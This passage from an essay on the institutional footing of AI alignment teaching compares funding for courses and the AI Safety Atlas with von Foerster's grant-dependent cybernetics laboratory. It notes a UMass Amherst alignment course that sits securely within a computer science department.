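AI alignment has more money than von Foerster's laboratory had, though some of it comes from a few funders. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the *AI Safety Atlas*, as Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) acknowledge. One of the foundation's grantmakers responded to the account of Harvard's course by offering to help other universities with the administrative costs of running their own. ARENA plans its courses around grant periods.

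Von Foerster's university never took over the wages his grants had paid. Some alignment teaching is already more secure. Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* lists the UMass Amherst course again for autumn 2026, with the same lecturer and three credits. Niekum teaches it as a computer scientist in a department with plenty of other students, so the course doesn't need an alignment department to survive. Control engineering at Reading lasted for decades on much the same terms, but in the end few people there taught anything Ashby would have called cybernetics.
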